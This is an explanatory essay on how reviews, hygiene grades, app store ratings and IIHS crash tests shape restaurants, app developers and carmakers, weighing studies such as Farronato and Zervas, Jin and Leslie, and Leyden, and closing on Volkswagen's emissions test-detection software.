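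The instrument is the average number of other Yelp reviews written by people who reviewed a restaurant more than 90 days before an inspection. A restaurant whose past reviewers average forty other reviews is more likely to receive a new review this month than one whose reviewers average four, because it attracts people who often write reviews, whether or not its kitchen has changed.

The calculation then uses only the differences in visibility that come from this habit. Suppose, with invented figures, that restaurants with keen reviewers are 10 percentage points more likely to have a recent review and break the informative codes 0.12 percentage points less often, relative to other codes. If the additional reviews explain the whole difference in hygiene, having a recent review reduces violations of the informative codes by 0.12 ÷ 0.10, or 1.2 percentage points, relative to other codes.

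The actual estimate was also 1.2 percentage points, about 7% of the base rate of 17%. Across the five informative codes, that is one fewer violation in about seventeen inspections. The estimate stayed at 1.2 under every set of controls. With the instrument in a different form, estimates in the published appendix range from 1.1 to 1.6.

The estimate is more fragile than this stability suggests. The appendix shows that under the strictest controls the reviewing habit no longer predicts new reviews, and the prediction depends instead on a companion variable that marks restaurants with no earlier reviewers. These controls compare each restaurant only with itself, so the result comes from comparing its inspections before and after Yelp users found it. Many of the earlier inspections are presumably the first at new restaurants, which may still be learning to keep food hot and may not yet have a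 certified supervisor. Both faults are among the five informative codes, so improvement with practice would look the same as an effect of reviews. With looser controls the reviewing habit does predict new reviews, but lasting differences between kinds of restaurant can then affect the result.

The result also depends on which codes count as informative. In an earlier version, Farronato and Zervas (2022) estimated an effect of 1.1 points and called the evidence "suggestive". The estimate changed sign when they counted more than six codes as informative. They pointed out that adding a code to one group removes it from the other, which changes both sides of the comparison. Even so, a general response to reviews should shrink gradually as less visible faults are added, so the reversal suggests that a few codes produce the result.

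The gap measures how restaurants do on informative codes relative to the rest, so it would appear if visible restaurants repaired more of the faults diners notice, or if they neglected the ones diners don't. A cook who shifted time from the drains to the hot food would produce the same gap. This is the multitasking problem, and it would leave the kitchen no cleaner overall.

The study therefore makes it plausible that review pressure slightly reduces the faults that diners notice, but it provides no evidence that reviews improve the rest of the kitchen. It also cannot show what would happen without inspectors, because the city kept inspecting throughout. In *Can Online Reviews Replace Health Inspectors?* (2026), a press release from the journal's publisher, INFORMS, Zervas describes reviews and regulation as complements rather than substitutes.

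### How most restaurants end up with an A

The letter grade is meant to show diners kitchen conditions they can't see. Inspectors give points for each violation, with more points for worse ones, and a total of 13 or less earns an A. A restaurant with 14 or more gets a second unannounced visit within a few weeks, usually from a different inspector. The score from that visit determines whether it gets an A, a B (14 to 27 points) or a C (28 or more). The restaurant must post the letter at its entrance, though it may show a "Grade Pending" card while it disputes a B or C.

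At the first inspection, 36% of restaurants earn an A. By the end of the cycle, 77% have an A, 17% have a B and 6% have a C. Among restaurants that already held an A when a new cycle began, 22% scored in the C range at the first inspection, but 2% ended with a C.

Some of this is real repair, since the restaurant has been told what is wrong and has a few weeks to fix it. But scores also bunch just below the grade boundaries. Far more restaurants score exactly 13 than a smooth spread of hygiene would produce. At second inspections this bunching is stronger, and a second cluster appears at 27, the last score that avoids a C. Inspectors have some discretion. For example, the points for hot food depend on how many dishes are too cool, so counting one fewer can turn a 14 into an A.

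The number of violations that inspectors list at first inspections shows no such bunching. Farronato and Zervas conclude that the list of violations reflects a kitchen's hygiene better than the score does, and they used it for all the results above. They cannot prove that inspectors are lenient, but inspectors clearly differ in how they score. Restaurant characteristics and the date explain about 8% of the variation in first-inspection scores, and adding the inspector's identity raises this to 18%.

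Earlier research by Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, found grade inflation in San Diego too, as well as inconsistent scoring in New York, according to the Transparency Policy Project (2015). When most restaurants display an A, the grade does little to distinguish a clean kitchen from one that barely earned its A on a second inspection. Farronato and Zervas found no detectable change in bookings at restaurants that lost an A, although they had only 1,261 such cases and the estimates were noisy.

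### Los Angeles and the hospital records

The best-known evidence for hygiene grades comes from Los Angeles. In November 1997 a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of filthy restaurant kitchens, and in January 1998 the county began issuing letter-grade cards for restaurant windows. Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found that inspection scores rose by 4.4 points out of 100, or 5.3%, where restaurants had to display the card, and by 3.25 points where display was voluntary.

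Customers responded too. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not change with its hygiene score. Once restaurants had to display the cards, revenue rose by 5.7% at those with an A and by 0.7% at those with a B, and fell by 1% at those with a C.

Jin and Leslie recognised that inspectors might have become more generous once a low score could cost a restaurant money, so they used an independent measure, hospital admissions for foodborne illness, which an inspector's leniency cannot lower. Admissions fell by 20% in Los Angeles relative to the rest of California. This finding made the cards a standard example of effective disclosure, and nearly thirty jurisdictions, including New York, later adopted restaurant grading.

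Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, challenged the Los Angeles result. While planning a randomised trial of grading around Seattle, they found that hospital admissions, their intended outcome, fluctuated too much to detect even a 20% effect. To understand why Los Angeles had been different, they extended the hospital records from five years to twenty-six and added reports of laboratory-confirmed illness.

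They reproduced the original result but found a different cause in the longer records. In the mid-1990s, before the cards were introduced, Southern California had one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history, apparently caused mainly by contaminated eggs from a single large ranch. As the outbreak faded, illness fell across the region. In 1998, the year the cards arrived, reported salmonella fell by 20% in Los Angeles and by 41% in neighbouring Orange County, which had no restaurant grades.

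Ho and colleagues then ran a placebo test, applying Jin and Leslie's model to the other Southern California counties as if they had introduced grade cards in 1998. None of these counties had changed its grading policy, yet the model estimated a drop in admissions of about 24%, compared with about 27% for Los Angeles in the same data.

In a reply with the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their conclusion. The drop in Los Angeles remains pronounced compared with central and northern California, but they accept that it is insignificant compared with the rest of Southern California. They suggest that the cards may have had spillover effects on neighbouring counties, for instance if restaurant chains raised standards across the region. But the outbreak is the better explanation, because spillovers cannot account for the part of the decline that came before the cards, and they would have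 had to benefit Orange County more than Los Angeles itself.

Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, so the evidence that diners responded to the cards still stands. Without the hospital records, though, the evidence that kitchens became cleaner depends on scores from inspectors who may have become more lenient.

*Digitizing Disclosure* (Dai and Luca, 2020) describes a later collaboration with Yelp and the city of San Francisco that made official hygiene scores easier to find by putting them on restaurants' Yelp pages. It reports that purchase intentions fell by 12% for low-scoring restaurants relative to the rest, and by a further 9% when Yelp showed a warning on the worst ones. Restaurants that received a warning were also less likely to get a second one. This improvement is again measured by inspectors' scores, so a slightly more lenient inspection could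 also have spared a restaurant the second warning.

### After the inspector leaves

An inspection records a restaurant's hygiene on one day, and a New York restaurant that earns an A at its first inspection is not normally inspected again for about a year. *A for Effort?* (Mejia, Mankad and Gopal, 2019) used Yelp reviews to follow New York restaurants between inspections and look for moral hazard, which means taking less care when someone else bears the consequences and nobody is checking. Hygiene worsened at roughly 30% of restaurants within 90 days of certification, according to Lab Manager's *Customer Reviews and Health Inspections Drive Consistent Good Hygiene at Restaurants*.

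Reviews are useful for this because they continue between inspections. But Mejia and colleagues detected the slippage by counting hygiene words chosen in advance, and diners can write only about what they experience. The 30% figure could therefore miss restaurants whose standards slipped only in ways diners couldn't notice. It could also include some that had a run of unhappy customers but no change in kitchen hygiene, since reviews predict even the most noticeable violations poorly. Frequent unannounced inspections would be more reliable, but they cost far more than reading reviews.

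## App stores: developer replies and Apple's rating reset

Researchers can check whether a repair followed a complaint more easily for apps than for restaurants, where reviews and inspections reveal only part of what happens in the kitchen. App stores date every update, and the developers of open-source apps publish each change to their code. The two main stores, Google Play for Android phones and Apple's App Store for iPhones, let users rate an app from one to five stars and write a review, to which the developer can reply. A hotel's reply mostly affects later guests, because the guest who complained has gone home, but a user who complains about an app often still has it, can see whether the fault has been fixed, and can change the rating.

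### What replies on Google Play achieved

Hassan, Tantithamthavorn and colleagues (2017), in *Studying the dialogue between users and developers of free apps*, tracked 2,328 popular free apps on Google Play from September to December 2015. The store shows only the latest version of a review, so they checked repeatedly for changes. They collected about 4.5 million reviews and 126,686 developer replies. The developers of two-thirds of the apps never replied to a review.

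Users raised their rating in 4.4% of the reviews that received a reply and in 0.7% of those that did not. This gap probably overstates the effect of replies, because developers mostly answered low ratings, which have more room to rise.

The team also read 347 replies from the ten apps that replied most. Of these, 63% thanked the user, 45% asked for more details and 25% explained how to solve the problem. Developers asked for a higher rating in 24% of the replies, advertised their other products in 14% and told the user to wait for an update in 9%. Only two of the 83 users asked for a higher rating gave one.

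The researchers read 94 of the exchanges that ended in a higher rating to find out why the rating rose. The last column of the table applies the shares they found to 1,000 reviews with a reply, about 44 of which would end with a higher rating.

| Why the user raised the rating | Share of the 94 | Per 1,000 reviews with a reply |
|---|---|---|
| The developer explained how to solve the problem, with no update | 34% | 15 |
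| The developer released an update that addressed the problem | 24% | 11 |
| The two sides settled it outside the store, for example by email | 13% | 6 |
| The developer asked a satisfied user for more stars | 7% | 3 |
| The user appreciated the reply, though the developer could not fix the problem | 6% | 3 |
| The problem was temporary and went away | 5% | 2 |
| The user raised a new issue, or the reason was unclear | 9% | 4 |

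About a quarter of the rating increases followed a change to the app, and only 6% followed a reply that offered no substantive help. With a sample of 94, each share could be off by up to ten percentage points.

The largest group is harder to classify because instructions solve the problem for the user who receives them, but the next user has the same problem. After a change to Android, AppLock, which locks other apps, stopped working for some people until they switched on a permission in the phone's settings. Its developers gave much the same instructions under 520 reviews. Hassan and colleagues suggest that developers treat such repetition as a sign that they should improve the app or publish the answer where everyone can find it.

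Replies without a fix sometimes led users to lower their ratings. In 38% of 87 exchanges where the user lowered the rating after a reply, the developer had asked for details. Some of these users were annoyed at being asked, and others gave the details but saw no fix.

A reply can also draw attention to a real fix. Google Play emails reviewers when a developer replies, but not when a developer releases a fix without replying. Apple's current developer guidance, *Ratings, reviews, and responses*, recommends replying to old complaints once an update has addressed them.

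### Following complaints into the code

In *Crowdsourcing User Reviews to Support the Evolution of Mobile Apps*, Palomba, Linares-Vásquez and colleagues (2018) studied fixes rather than replies. They used 100 open-source Android apps, whose code histories show what developers changed and when. Their software discarded reviews that gave no reason for their verdict, such as "great app!", and compared the wording of each remaining review with the notes developers had attached to code changes and bug reports before the next release. They counted a close match as a request that the developer had carried out.

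On average, developers carried out 49% of the informative requests. In the next release, the average rating fell by 0.21 stars for the quarter of apps whose developers acted on the smallest share. It rose by 0.20 stars for the middle half and by 0.33 for the quarter whose developers acted on the largest share.

The 49% is an average across apps, so an app with five informative reviews counts as much as one with five hundred. The share of all complaints that led to a repair may be far smaller. To test their software, the researchers looked by hand for links between reviews and changes in ten apps. Of the 5,691 reviews, 1,649 were informative, but the researchers could tie only 74 to a change.

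Palomba and colleagues acknowledge that the rating gains don't prove users were rewarding the repairs. A developer who acts on many requests probably improves the app in other ways too, and may already have planned some of the changes. More direct evidence comes from people who reviewed the same app twice. In 29 cases a user complained, the developer fixed the fault, and the user returned to praise the new version, raising their rating by an average of 3.7 stars. A change in who writes reviews, which explained much of the rise in Texas hotel ratings, cannot explain these gains. In eight other cases the developer did not fix the fault and the user came back still unhappy. The team was looking for such cases, so they show that a repair can win over a critic but not how often it does.

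Developers also learned about bugs from reviews. One developer in the team's survey had no Samsung S4 to test on and found a bug specific to that phone because its owners described it. Of the 73 developers who answered, 87% said they used reviews often or very often when planning a release, and 90% had seen their ratings rise after acting on requests. But the team had written to 2,567 developers, and those who care about reviews were presumably the most likely to answer.

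### When an update cost a developer its stars

For nearly a decade, Apple's App Store gave developers with good ratings a reason not to release fixes. From 2008, the rating it displayed most prominently covered only the current version of an app, so every update, however small, reset it. The store then showed "No Ratings" until five people had rated the new version. In 2014, the developer Wil Shipley described being "scared out of my head" that the first two or three reviewers would dislike an update and that nobody would then find the app.

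Apple unexpectedly announced in mid-2017 that it would drop the rule that reset an app's rating with every update. From 19 September, when it released iOS 11, developers could choose with each update whether to keep or reset their rating. Leyden (2025) used the change to measure how much the old rule had discouraged updates in *Platform Design and Innovation Incentives*.

Apple's reset rule should have discouraged updates to highly rated apps and encouraged updates to low-rated ones. An app rated 4.7 had a lot to lose from a reset, while one rated 1.9 might gain, because customers may prefer an unknown app to one they know is bad. The developer of a low-rated app could escape its poor reputation for a while by releasing almost any update, even one that fixed nothing. If developers responded to these incentives, they should have updated highly rated apps more often relative to low-rated ones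 once the rule ended.

Leyden's working paper (2021, revised in 2023) follows apps that regularly appeared in the top 200 of their category for a year on either side of the change, which gives about 1.5 million weekly observations. It relates an app's chance of being updated each week to its current rating. The calculation compares each app with itself over time and removes the effect of anything that affected a whole category in a given week, such as a new iPhone. This works much like difference-in-differences, with highly rated apps as the group the rule affected most.

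Under the old rule, each additional star was associated with a 1.65 percentage point lower chance of an update in a given week, compared with 0.58 points after the change. Higher-rated apps still updated less, perhaps because they needed less repair, but the gap shrank by 1.07 points per star. Leyden multiplies this by the average rating of about four stars to get a 4.3-point increase in the weekly chance of an update, a third of the 12.7% of apps that updated in a typical week before the change. That would take an average app from one update every two months to one every six weeks. In a summary of the published article, *Platform design can stifle innovation*, Leyden puts the increase in update frequency at about 35%, from every seven weeks to every five and a half.

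The shift was immediate and lasted through the following year. It was almost three times as large for apps outside the top quarter of the download rankings (1.15 points per star) as for those in it (0.41). Leyden contrasts Microsoft Word, which hardly needs its stars to find customers, with Ulysses, a niche writing app that may depend on them.

In the model of fixing and replying, the old rule made s, the credit that customers give for a fix, negative, because the developer lost its stars before anyone could try the improved app. Suppose s is −0.1, k is zero, and private motives again add 2 to the value of each unit of fixing. The developer's effort on fixing is then 2 when the weight on ratings, w, is zero, 1 when w is 10, and zero when w is 20. Developers who rely most on ratings should therefore have held back most on fixes, as Leyden found.

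The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The share of apps updating in a given week rose only from 12.7% before the change to 13.5% after it. Leyden's estimate of a third is larger because it multiplies the change per star by the average app's four stars, which in effect compares that app with one rated zero, a rating no app can have. Within the range of real ratings, the figures imply that a five-star app's weekly chance of an update rose by 2.1 percentage points more than a three-star app's.

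The displayed rating also began to measure something different. Under the old rule, a botched release soon led to a low rating, and the developer would hurry out a repair. Once ratings carried over, one bad release hardly moved an average built up over years. The link between low ratings and quick updates could therefore have weakened even if no developer feared losing stars. But this would not easily explain why the top quarter of apps responded so much less, so fear of losing stars probably accounts for at least part of the effect.

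### What counting updates leaves out

An update is only a rough proxy for a repair, since a release may fix twenty bugs, merely change an icon, or introduce new faults. Under the old rule, developers may have done the same work but released it in fewer, larger updates, in which case users would have waited longer for repairs but still received them.

Leyden's working paper looks for signs of such bundling in the mix of updates. If developers had been saving up small fixes, these should make up a larger share of updates once the penalty was gone. Judged by version number, where going from 12.1 to 12.2 is a small update and going to 13.0 is a large one, small updates did become relatively more common among highly rated apps. But when software used developers' release notes to classify updates as bug fixes or new features, the change was too small to distinguish from zero. Leyden reads this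 as suggestive evidence that the rule prevented some updates as well as delaying others.

The published article adds that average ratings and the number of new ratings both rose after the change, which Leyden takes as a sign of better apps. But Apple had introduced its standard rating prompt earlier in 2017, and prompts raise ratings without any change to the software. In *The App Updating Conundrum*, Gutt, Neumann and colleagues (2019) found that the effect of an update under the old rule depended on whether it added features or was only maintenance, and on whether the developer chose to make it or had to because of changes by Apple, differences that a simple count of updates misses.

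The new rule also has a weakness, because a rating that carries over can hide a decline. Milan (2026), in *App Store*, reported an analysis of nearly 12,000 App Store reviews in which recent ratings were more than a star below the overall average for over half of the apps. Some of that gap may arise because written reviews take effort and attract people with complaints, while the overall average includes everyone who tapped a star when the app asked.

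### Asking at a happy moment

Apple lets an app ask for a rating up to three times in 365 days. It tells developers to ask when users are "most likely to feel satisfaction", such as after finishing a level or a task. The sample code in Apple's *Requesting App Store reviews* waits until someone has completed a process several times, so it doesn't ask users whose app keeps crashing before the end.

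Apple's Podcasts app shows how much a rating prompt can raise an app's score. In early October 2021 it had 1.8 stars from about 1,000 ratings. Apple added a prompt with iOS 15.1, released on 25 October, and by mid-November the app had 4.6 stars from more than 18,000 ratings, according to AppleInsider's *Apple seemingly inflates Podcasts app rating with new review prompt*. The 17,000 or so new ratings must have averaged nearly 4.8. Apple had made no major changes to the app, according to MacRumors' *New Apple Podcasts Rating Prompt Artificially Boosts App Store Score* (2021).

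Many users thought they were rating the show they were listening to. Birchtree's *I reviewed the last 100 Apple Podcasts app reviews and they're hilarious* (2021) sorted the latest written reviews by hand. The 59 about the app gave it an average of two stars, roughly its rating before the prompt, and the 41 about a show all gave five. Ratings can also fall for reasons unrelated to how an app works, as ChatGPT's did in 2026 when a boycott brought a surge of one-star reviews.

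Most prompts cause less confusion, and like TripAdvisor's review requests they reach contented people, which may make a rating more representative. But they appear to reduce what developers learn. Average ratings rose at 90% of apps after the iOS prompt arrived, while 76% received fewer written reviews, according to industry figures on Business 2 Community, a marketing site. The figures come from a vendor and deserve caution, but if they are roughly right, many developers received fewer descriptions of what was wrong with their apps.

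Developers can hardly opt out of prompting users for reviews. Steven Troughton-Smith, a developer quoted in Daring Fireball's *Follow-Up Regarding App Store Reviews, Which Are Definitely Busted* (2026), says that prompts are the difference between five positive reviews and thousands, and that Apple's editors tend to feature apps with thousands. John Gruber, who writes the site, thinks prompts are bad for users but would probably include them in an app of his own.

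### Faults that users cannot see

In these studies, developers acted on complaints about things users had noticed, such as crashes and missing buttons. How an app handles personal data is mostly a credence quality. Someone can use a fitness app for years without learning that it sends their location to an advertiser.

Users report some security problems. *Exploring Ethical Concerns of Mobile Applications from App Reviews* (2026), a survey of earlier research, lists complaints about intrusive permission requests, unauthorised charges and hacked accounts. A few reviewers mentioned missing encryption. But most of these problems are visible on the screen or have already cost the user money.

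Since 2022 Google Play has shown a label on each app's page that summarises what data the app collects and shares. Developers fill in the label themselves, and nobody systematically checks it against what the app does. *Disclosure Divergence* (Khatun and Bello, 2026) compared the labels of 6,051 apps with the same developers' privacy policies. The two disagreed on about a third of the data types, mostly because the label left out something the policy disclosed. Mismatches were common even among highly rated and widely downloaded apps.

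The study measured disagreement between apps' labels and their policies, which can occur without a data leak. A lawyer may have written a policy broad enough to cover data that the app never handles. The language model that the researchers used to read the policies also made some mistakes. Still, a developer could correct an incomplete label in an afternoon, and developers can apparently earn high ratings without doing so.

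Evidence from health apps, by contrast, suggests that reviews do reflect substantive flaws. Stevenson and Das (2025), in *Your Doctor is Spying on You*, scanned the code of 272 Android health apps for security flaws and collected 2.56 million reviews of them. Of these apps, 42 allowed unencrypted traffic and 22 accepted any server's proof of identity, even a forged one. Apps with these kinds of flaws tended to have a larger share of negative or neutral reviews. The correlation was 0.62 for requesting more permissions than needed, 0.54 for weak cryptography and 0.47 for unencrypted data, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

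These correlations are strong, but users had probably not detected the flaws. The reviewers complained more about failed logins and inconsistent password rules than about privacy. A careless developer is likely to produce both a broken login page and weak encryption, so bad reviews can be a sign of hidden security flaws. That sign becomes less reliable once developers act on the reviews, because fixing the login page stops the complaints without fixing the encryption.

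Developers who use reviews to decide what to fix are unlikely to learn about problems with encryption. When Palomba and colleagues asked 73 developers what they looked for in reviews, 75% said bugs and 68% said ideas for new features. Others mentioned battery use, screen design and encouragement. The categories in their answers did not include security or privacy.

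## Car crash tests: stronger on the tested side

Crash protection is mostly a credence quality, like encryption in an app. Most people never have a serious crash in their car, and those who do can't tell how they would have fared in a different one. But they can look up how the model did in crash tests. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a nonprofit that car insurers fund, is one of the organisations that publish these results in the United States. It rates models as good, acceptable, marginal or poor, and gives Top Safety Pick awards to those that do well across its tests.

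### The small overlap test

By 2012 nearly every new car earned a good rating in the institute's older frontal test, known as moderate overlap, in which 40% of the car's front hits a barrier. About a quarter of the frontal crashes that still killed or seriously injured drivers of good-rated cars were small overlap crashes, in which only the front corner hits a tree, a pole or another vehicle, according to IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023).

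In 2012 the institute therefore began driving cars at 40 mph (64 km/h) into a rigid barrier that overlaps only 25% of the front, on the driver's side. This type of crash largely misses the car's main front structure and sends the force into the wheel, the suspension and the wall in front of the driver's feet. The rating combines intrusion (how far the structure is pushed into the driver's space) with injury measurements from a dummy and engineers' judgement of how well the belt and airbags controlled the dummy's movement. Because the rating relies heavily on measurement, it leaves less room for the leniency that may explain why New York restaurant scores bunch just inside an A.

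The test procedure is also public. IIHS's *Small Overlap Frontal Crashworthiness Evaluation Crash Test Protocol (Version VI)* (2017) specifies the speed to within 1 km/h and the overlap to within one percentage point, so a carmaker's engineers know what a car has to withstand.

Only about 10% of the first vehicles tested earned a good rating, and 40% rated poor. By mid-2016, 13 manufacturers had changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of those earned a good rating after the changes, according to IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016).

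Engineers had three main ways to improve a car. They could strengthen the cabin, usually by reinforcing the door frame. They could extend the bumper or add structures that push the car sideways off the barrier. They could also connect the frame under the fender to the car's main rails, so that more of the front absorbed the force. The Honda CR-V, a small SUV, was rated marginal in 2012, with more than a foot of intrusion. For 2015 Honda changed the front structure, cabin, belts and airbags, and intrusion fell to 5 inches, according to IIHS's *Status Report* (2014).

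These repairs could create new problems. A stiffer cabin slows down more abruptly, and a car that glances off the barrier throws the driver towards the door, where the head may miss the airbag. *Structural design strategies for improved small overlap crashworthiness performance* (Mueller, Brethwaite and colleagues, 2014) compared eight models before and after redesign. Intrusion fell by 6 to 45 centimetres, but in three cases the risk of injury rose because the carmaker had not adapted the belts and airbags well enough. A test that measured only the car's structure would not have detected the increased risk.

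The 2015 Kia Sedona, a minivan, earned a good rating without any structural change. In its first test, the driver's door opened and the structure crumpled badly. IIHS had unlocked the doors beforehand, as it did for any car whose owner could switch off automatic locking. Kia removed that option and planned to change the setting on minivans it had already built. IIHS then repeated the test with the doors locked and rated the Sedona good. The change was cheap, but it protects owners who would otherwise have driven with the doors unlocked.

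### The passenger's side

The institute had crashed only the driver's side because every car has a driver but many carry no passenger. Its engineers then noticed that some new reinforcements were only on the left side. *Driver, Passenger May Not Get Same Crash Protection* (Mays, 2015) quotes IIHS spokesman Russ Rader, who called this a "Band-Aid approach" for models years away from a full redesign. The institute didn't want to discourage it, because a quick fix to one side was better than none.

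In 2016 the institute published the results of crashing seven small SUVs on the passenger's side. All seven had good ratings for the driver.

| Model | Same appearance on both sides, without the bumper cover | Passenger-side rating | What happened on the passenger's side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 Hyundai Tucson | Yes | Good | About the same intrusion as on the driver's side |
| 2015 Buick Encore | Yes | Acceptable | The structure held equally well, but the driver dummy's head slid between the airbags |
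| 2015 Honda CR-V | Yes | Acceptable | Slightly more intrusion |
| 2015 Mazda CX-5 | Yes | Acceptable | Substantially more intrusion |
| 2014 Subaru Forester | Yes | Marginal | Substantially more intrusion |
| 2014 Nissan Rogue | No | Marginal | 10 inches more intrusion, and the door hinge pillar tore off |
| 2015 Toyota RAV4 | No | Poor | 13 inches more intrusion, and the door opened |

Mueller and Nolan (2016), in *Comparison of vehicle structure and occupant responses*, identified greater intrusion on the right as the main reason for the lower ratings. Even an engineer who removed the bumper cover could not always have predicted this difference. The Forester looked the same on both sides, but the institute thinks Subaru probably used a stronger material or slightly thicker metal on the left.

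The tests alone can't show that carmakers neglected the passenger's side because nobody tested it. The supports for the steering wheel and pedals also brace the driver's side, so no car is perfectly symmetrical. But IIHS also ran the moderate overlap test on the passenger's side of the RAV4 and the CR-V, and both did well enough for a good rating. Countries that drive on the left already ran that test on the American passenger's side, while only IIHS ran the small overlap test. The RAV4 was therefore weak on the right in the small overlap crash, which nobody had been testing on that side, even though it was strong there in the moderate overlap crash.

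Toyota confirmed the explanation in a statement quoted by Meier (2016), in *IIHS Finds Front Passenger Gets Less Crash Protection, May Add New Test*. It said it had improved the driver's side immediately instead of waiting to re-engineer both, and that its newer designs, starting with the 2016 Prius, protected both sides. A year earlier, when Mays asked carmakers whether they had strengthened only one side, Toyota declined to answer, saying the information was proprietary. Honda said it gave both sides the same protection. The small difference between the CR-V's two sides is roughly consistent with that. Fiat Chrysler replied that it designed for real-world safety, not for other people's tests.

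The institute began rating the passenger's side in 2017 and required an acceptable or good rating for its top award for 2018. Of the first 13 midsize cars, ten rated good, one acceptable and two marginal, according to IIHS's *Ten out of 13 midsize cars earn good ratings* (2017). None had the severe structural weakness of the RAV4 or the Rogue, and many had better passenger airbags that seemed designed for the test. The institute had announced a year earlier that it might add a passenger-side rating, so some carmakers had probably started work before the ratings began.

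Other kinds of vehicle took longer to improve. Gray (2018) reported in *Fortune* that two of eight midsize SUVs, the Ford Explorer and Fiat Chrysler's Jeep Grand Cherokee, rated poor on the passenger's side. The Explorer had already rated only marginal on the driver's side, so its structure was weak generally, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Passenger-Side Tests of Midsize SUVs Reveal Some Major Flaws*. In 2019, Automotive World reported that one of 11 pickups rated poor on the passenger's side and five rated marginal, although most by then rated good on the driver's side. By March 2023, nearly every vehicle the institute tested earned a good rating on both sides.

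### Whether fewer drivers died

A better rating could mean only that carmakers had become good at this test. Road deaths are an independent measure, because a carmaker can lower them only by making cars that protect people. In *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk*, Teoh and Monfort (2023) used data from 2012 to 2020 to divide the number of drivers killed in frontal crashes by the number involved in police-recorded frontal crashes. They adjusted for driver age and sex, vehicle type and weight, and the number of vehicles in the crash.

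Drivers of good-rated vehicles were 12% less likely to die than drivers of poor-rated ones. The reduction was 11% for acceptable vehicles and 5% for marginal ones, but the 5% reduction was not statistically significant. By these estimates, improving a vehicle from poor to acceptable gives its drivers nearly all the measured protection, although the awards now require a good rating.

The 12% probably understates the benefit in the crashes the test imitates. Federal records don't identify small overlap crashes, so the study had to include every frontal crash. If small overlap crashes cause a quarter of frontal deaths in poor-rated cars, and a good rating helps only in those crashes, small overlap deaths would have to fall by 0.12 ÷ 0.25, or 48%, to reduce all frontal deaths by 12%. The true drop in small overlap deaths is probably smaller, since a stronger cabin should also help in other frontal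 crashes.

The study compared different cars, so it can't fully separate the effect of the tested features from that of other differences between them. Good-rated models tend to be newer designs, which may have other improvements that save lives. Automatic braking, also more common in newer cars, could bias the result the other way, because it prevents many minor collisions and so raises the number of deaths per crash. Both researchers work for the institute, which has an interest in showing that its ratings matter. Even so, this evidence is stronger than the hospital records for Los Angeles restaurants, where the apparent benefit disappeared in a comparison with neighbouring counties. Tests of the same models before and after redesign also show that the cabins became stronger, which gives the crash results a clear physical cause.

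The study covered only drivers, so it has no results for the passengers whom the early repairs left out. But its findings suggest that protection carries over to crashes that differ somewhat from the test. *Development of a frontal small overlap crashworthiness evaluation test* suggests the same, because one vehicle did best in every version of the small overlap crash that the institute tried.

### When nearly every car passes

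The institute's side test, in which a moving barrier hits the car's side, followed a similar course. When it began in 2003, about one model in five earned a good rating, and by 2021 almost all did. *IIHS side crash test ratings and occupant death risk in real-world crashes* (Teoh and Lund, 2011) analysed ten years of crash data and found that drivers of good-rated vehicles were 70% less likely to die in a left-side crash than drivers of poor-rated ones. Side crashes still accounted for 23% of deaths among vehicle occupants in 2019.

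In 2021 the institute introduced a harder version of the test. The barrier now weighs 4,200 pounds (1,900 kg) instead of 3,300 (1,500 kg) and travels at 37 mph instead of 31. Impact energy increases with weight and with the square of speed, so the new barrier hits with about 1.8 times the energy. Its front also bends around the pillar between the front and rear doors, as a real SUV's does, and pushes the doors inward. The first 20 small SUVs tested all had good ratings on the old test. IIHS's *Small SUVs struggle in new, tougher side test* (2021) reports that on the new one, the Mazda CX-5 was rated good, nine others acceptable, eight marginal and two poor.

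These results are weaker evidence of designing for the test than the passenger-side results. The passenger test repeated the same crash on the other side of the car, whereas this test used a harder crash, which would lower scores anyway. Consumer Reports' *Midsized SUVs Do Well in Tougher IIHS Side Impact Testing* also points out that the 20 SUVs were on sale before their makers could adapt them. But the results show that the old rating had stopped distinguishing between cars. A buyer comparing the CX-5 with the Honda HR-V would have seen two good ratings, although in the harder crash the HR-V's pillar began to tear away and its side crushed in almost to the middle of the driver's seat.

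Carmakers improved again. The institute made the new side test part of its awards in 2023, along with other stricter rules, and the number of winners at the start of the year fell from 101 to 48. From 2024 IIHS required a good side rating for either award. The winners that IIHS (2026) announced in March 2026 include the HR-V, which had rated poor in 2021, and the Hyundai Tucson and Kia Sportage, which had rated marginal. The redesigned Kia Telluride, which had also started with a marginal rating, joined them in September, according to IIHS's *Two additional models garner Top Safety Pick+ awards* (2026). Some carmakers made improvements partway through the model year, so IIHS (2025) limited several awards to cars built after a particular month.

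A study by the institute and the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, described in the 2014 *Status Report*, found that in models from 2007 onwards, belted people in the back had a higher risk of death than those in the front, after adjusting for age and sex. The front seat, which the tests covered, had become safer, while the risk in the back was similar across all the model years in the study. This is a mild form of the multitasking problem, since protection in the back seems to have stayed the same rather than declined.

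When the institute added a rear dummy to its moderate overlap test in 2022, the earlier pattern returned. All 13 midsize SUVs in IIHS's *Rear passenger protection falls short in most midsize SUVs* protected the driver very well, but only four earned a good rating. Two years after the change, about 60% of the 2025 models IIHS had tested rated acceptable or good. Although families buy minivans for their back seats, no minivan was among the award winners announced in March 2026, when both awards required a good rating on this test.

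The institute used insurance claims to find out what its old whiplash test had missed. It had stopped testing head restraints in 2022 because nearly every vehicle passed, yet some models with good ratings still had more neck injury claims than others. Researchers tested the seats of 36 vehicles at three speeds and looked for the measurements that best matched the claims. IIHS (2026) reported in January that only four of 18 small SUVs rated good on the resulting test. The Hyundai Tucson and Mazda CX-50 rated poor. Both won the institute's highest award two months later, because the whiplash test doesn't yet count towards it.

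### Volkswagen's diesel engines

A car body responds to a barrier the same way in a laboratory as beside a road, but software can respond differently when it detects a test. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting about 482,000 diesel cars with software that turned emission controls fully on only during official tests. The software detected a test from signs such as steering wheel position, speed and how long the engine had been running. The cars met the limits for nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs, in the laboratory but emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount on the road. Volkswagen then acknowledged that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

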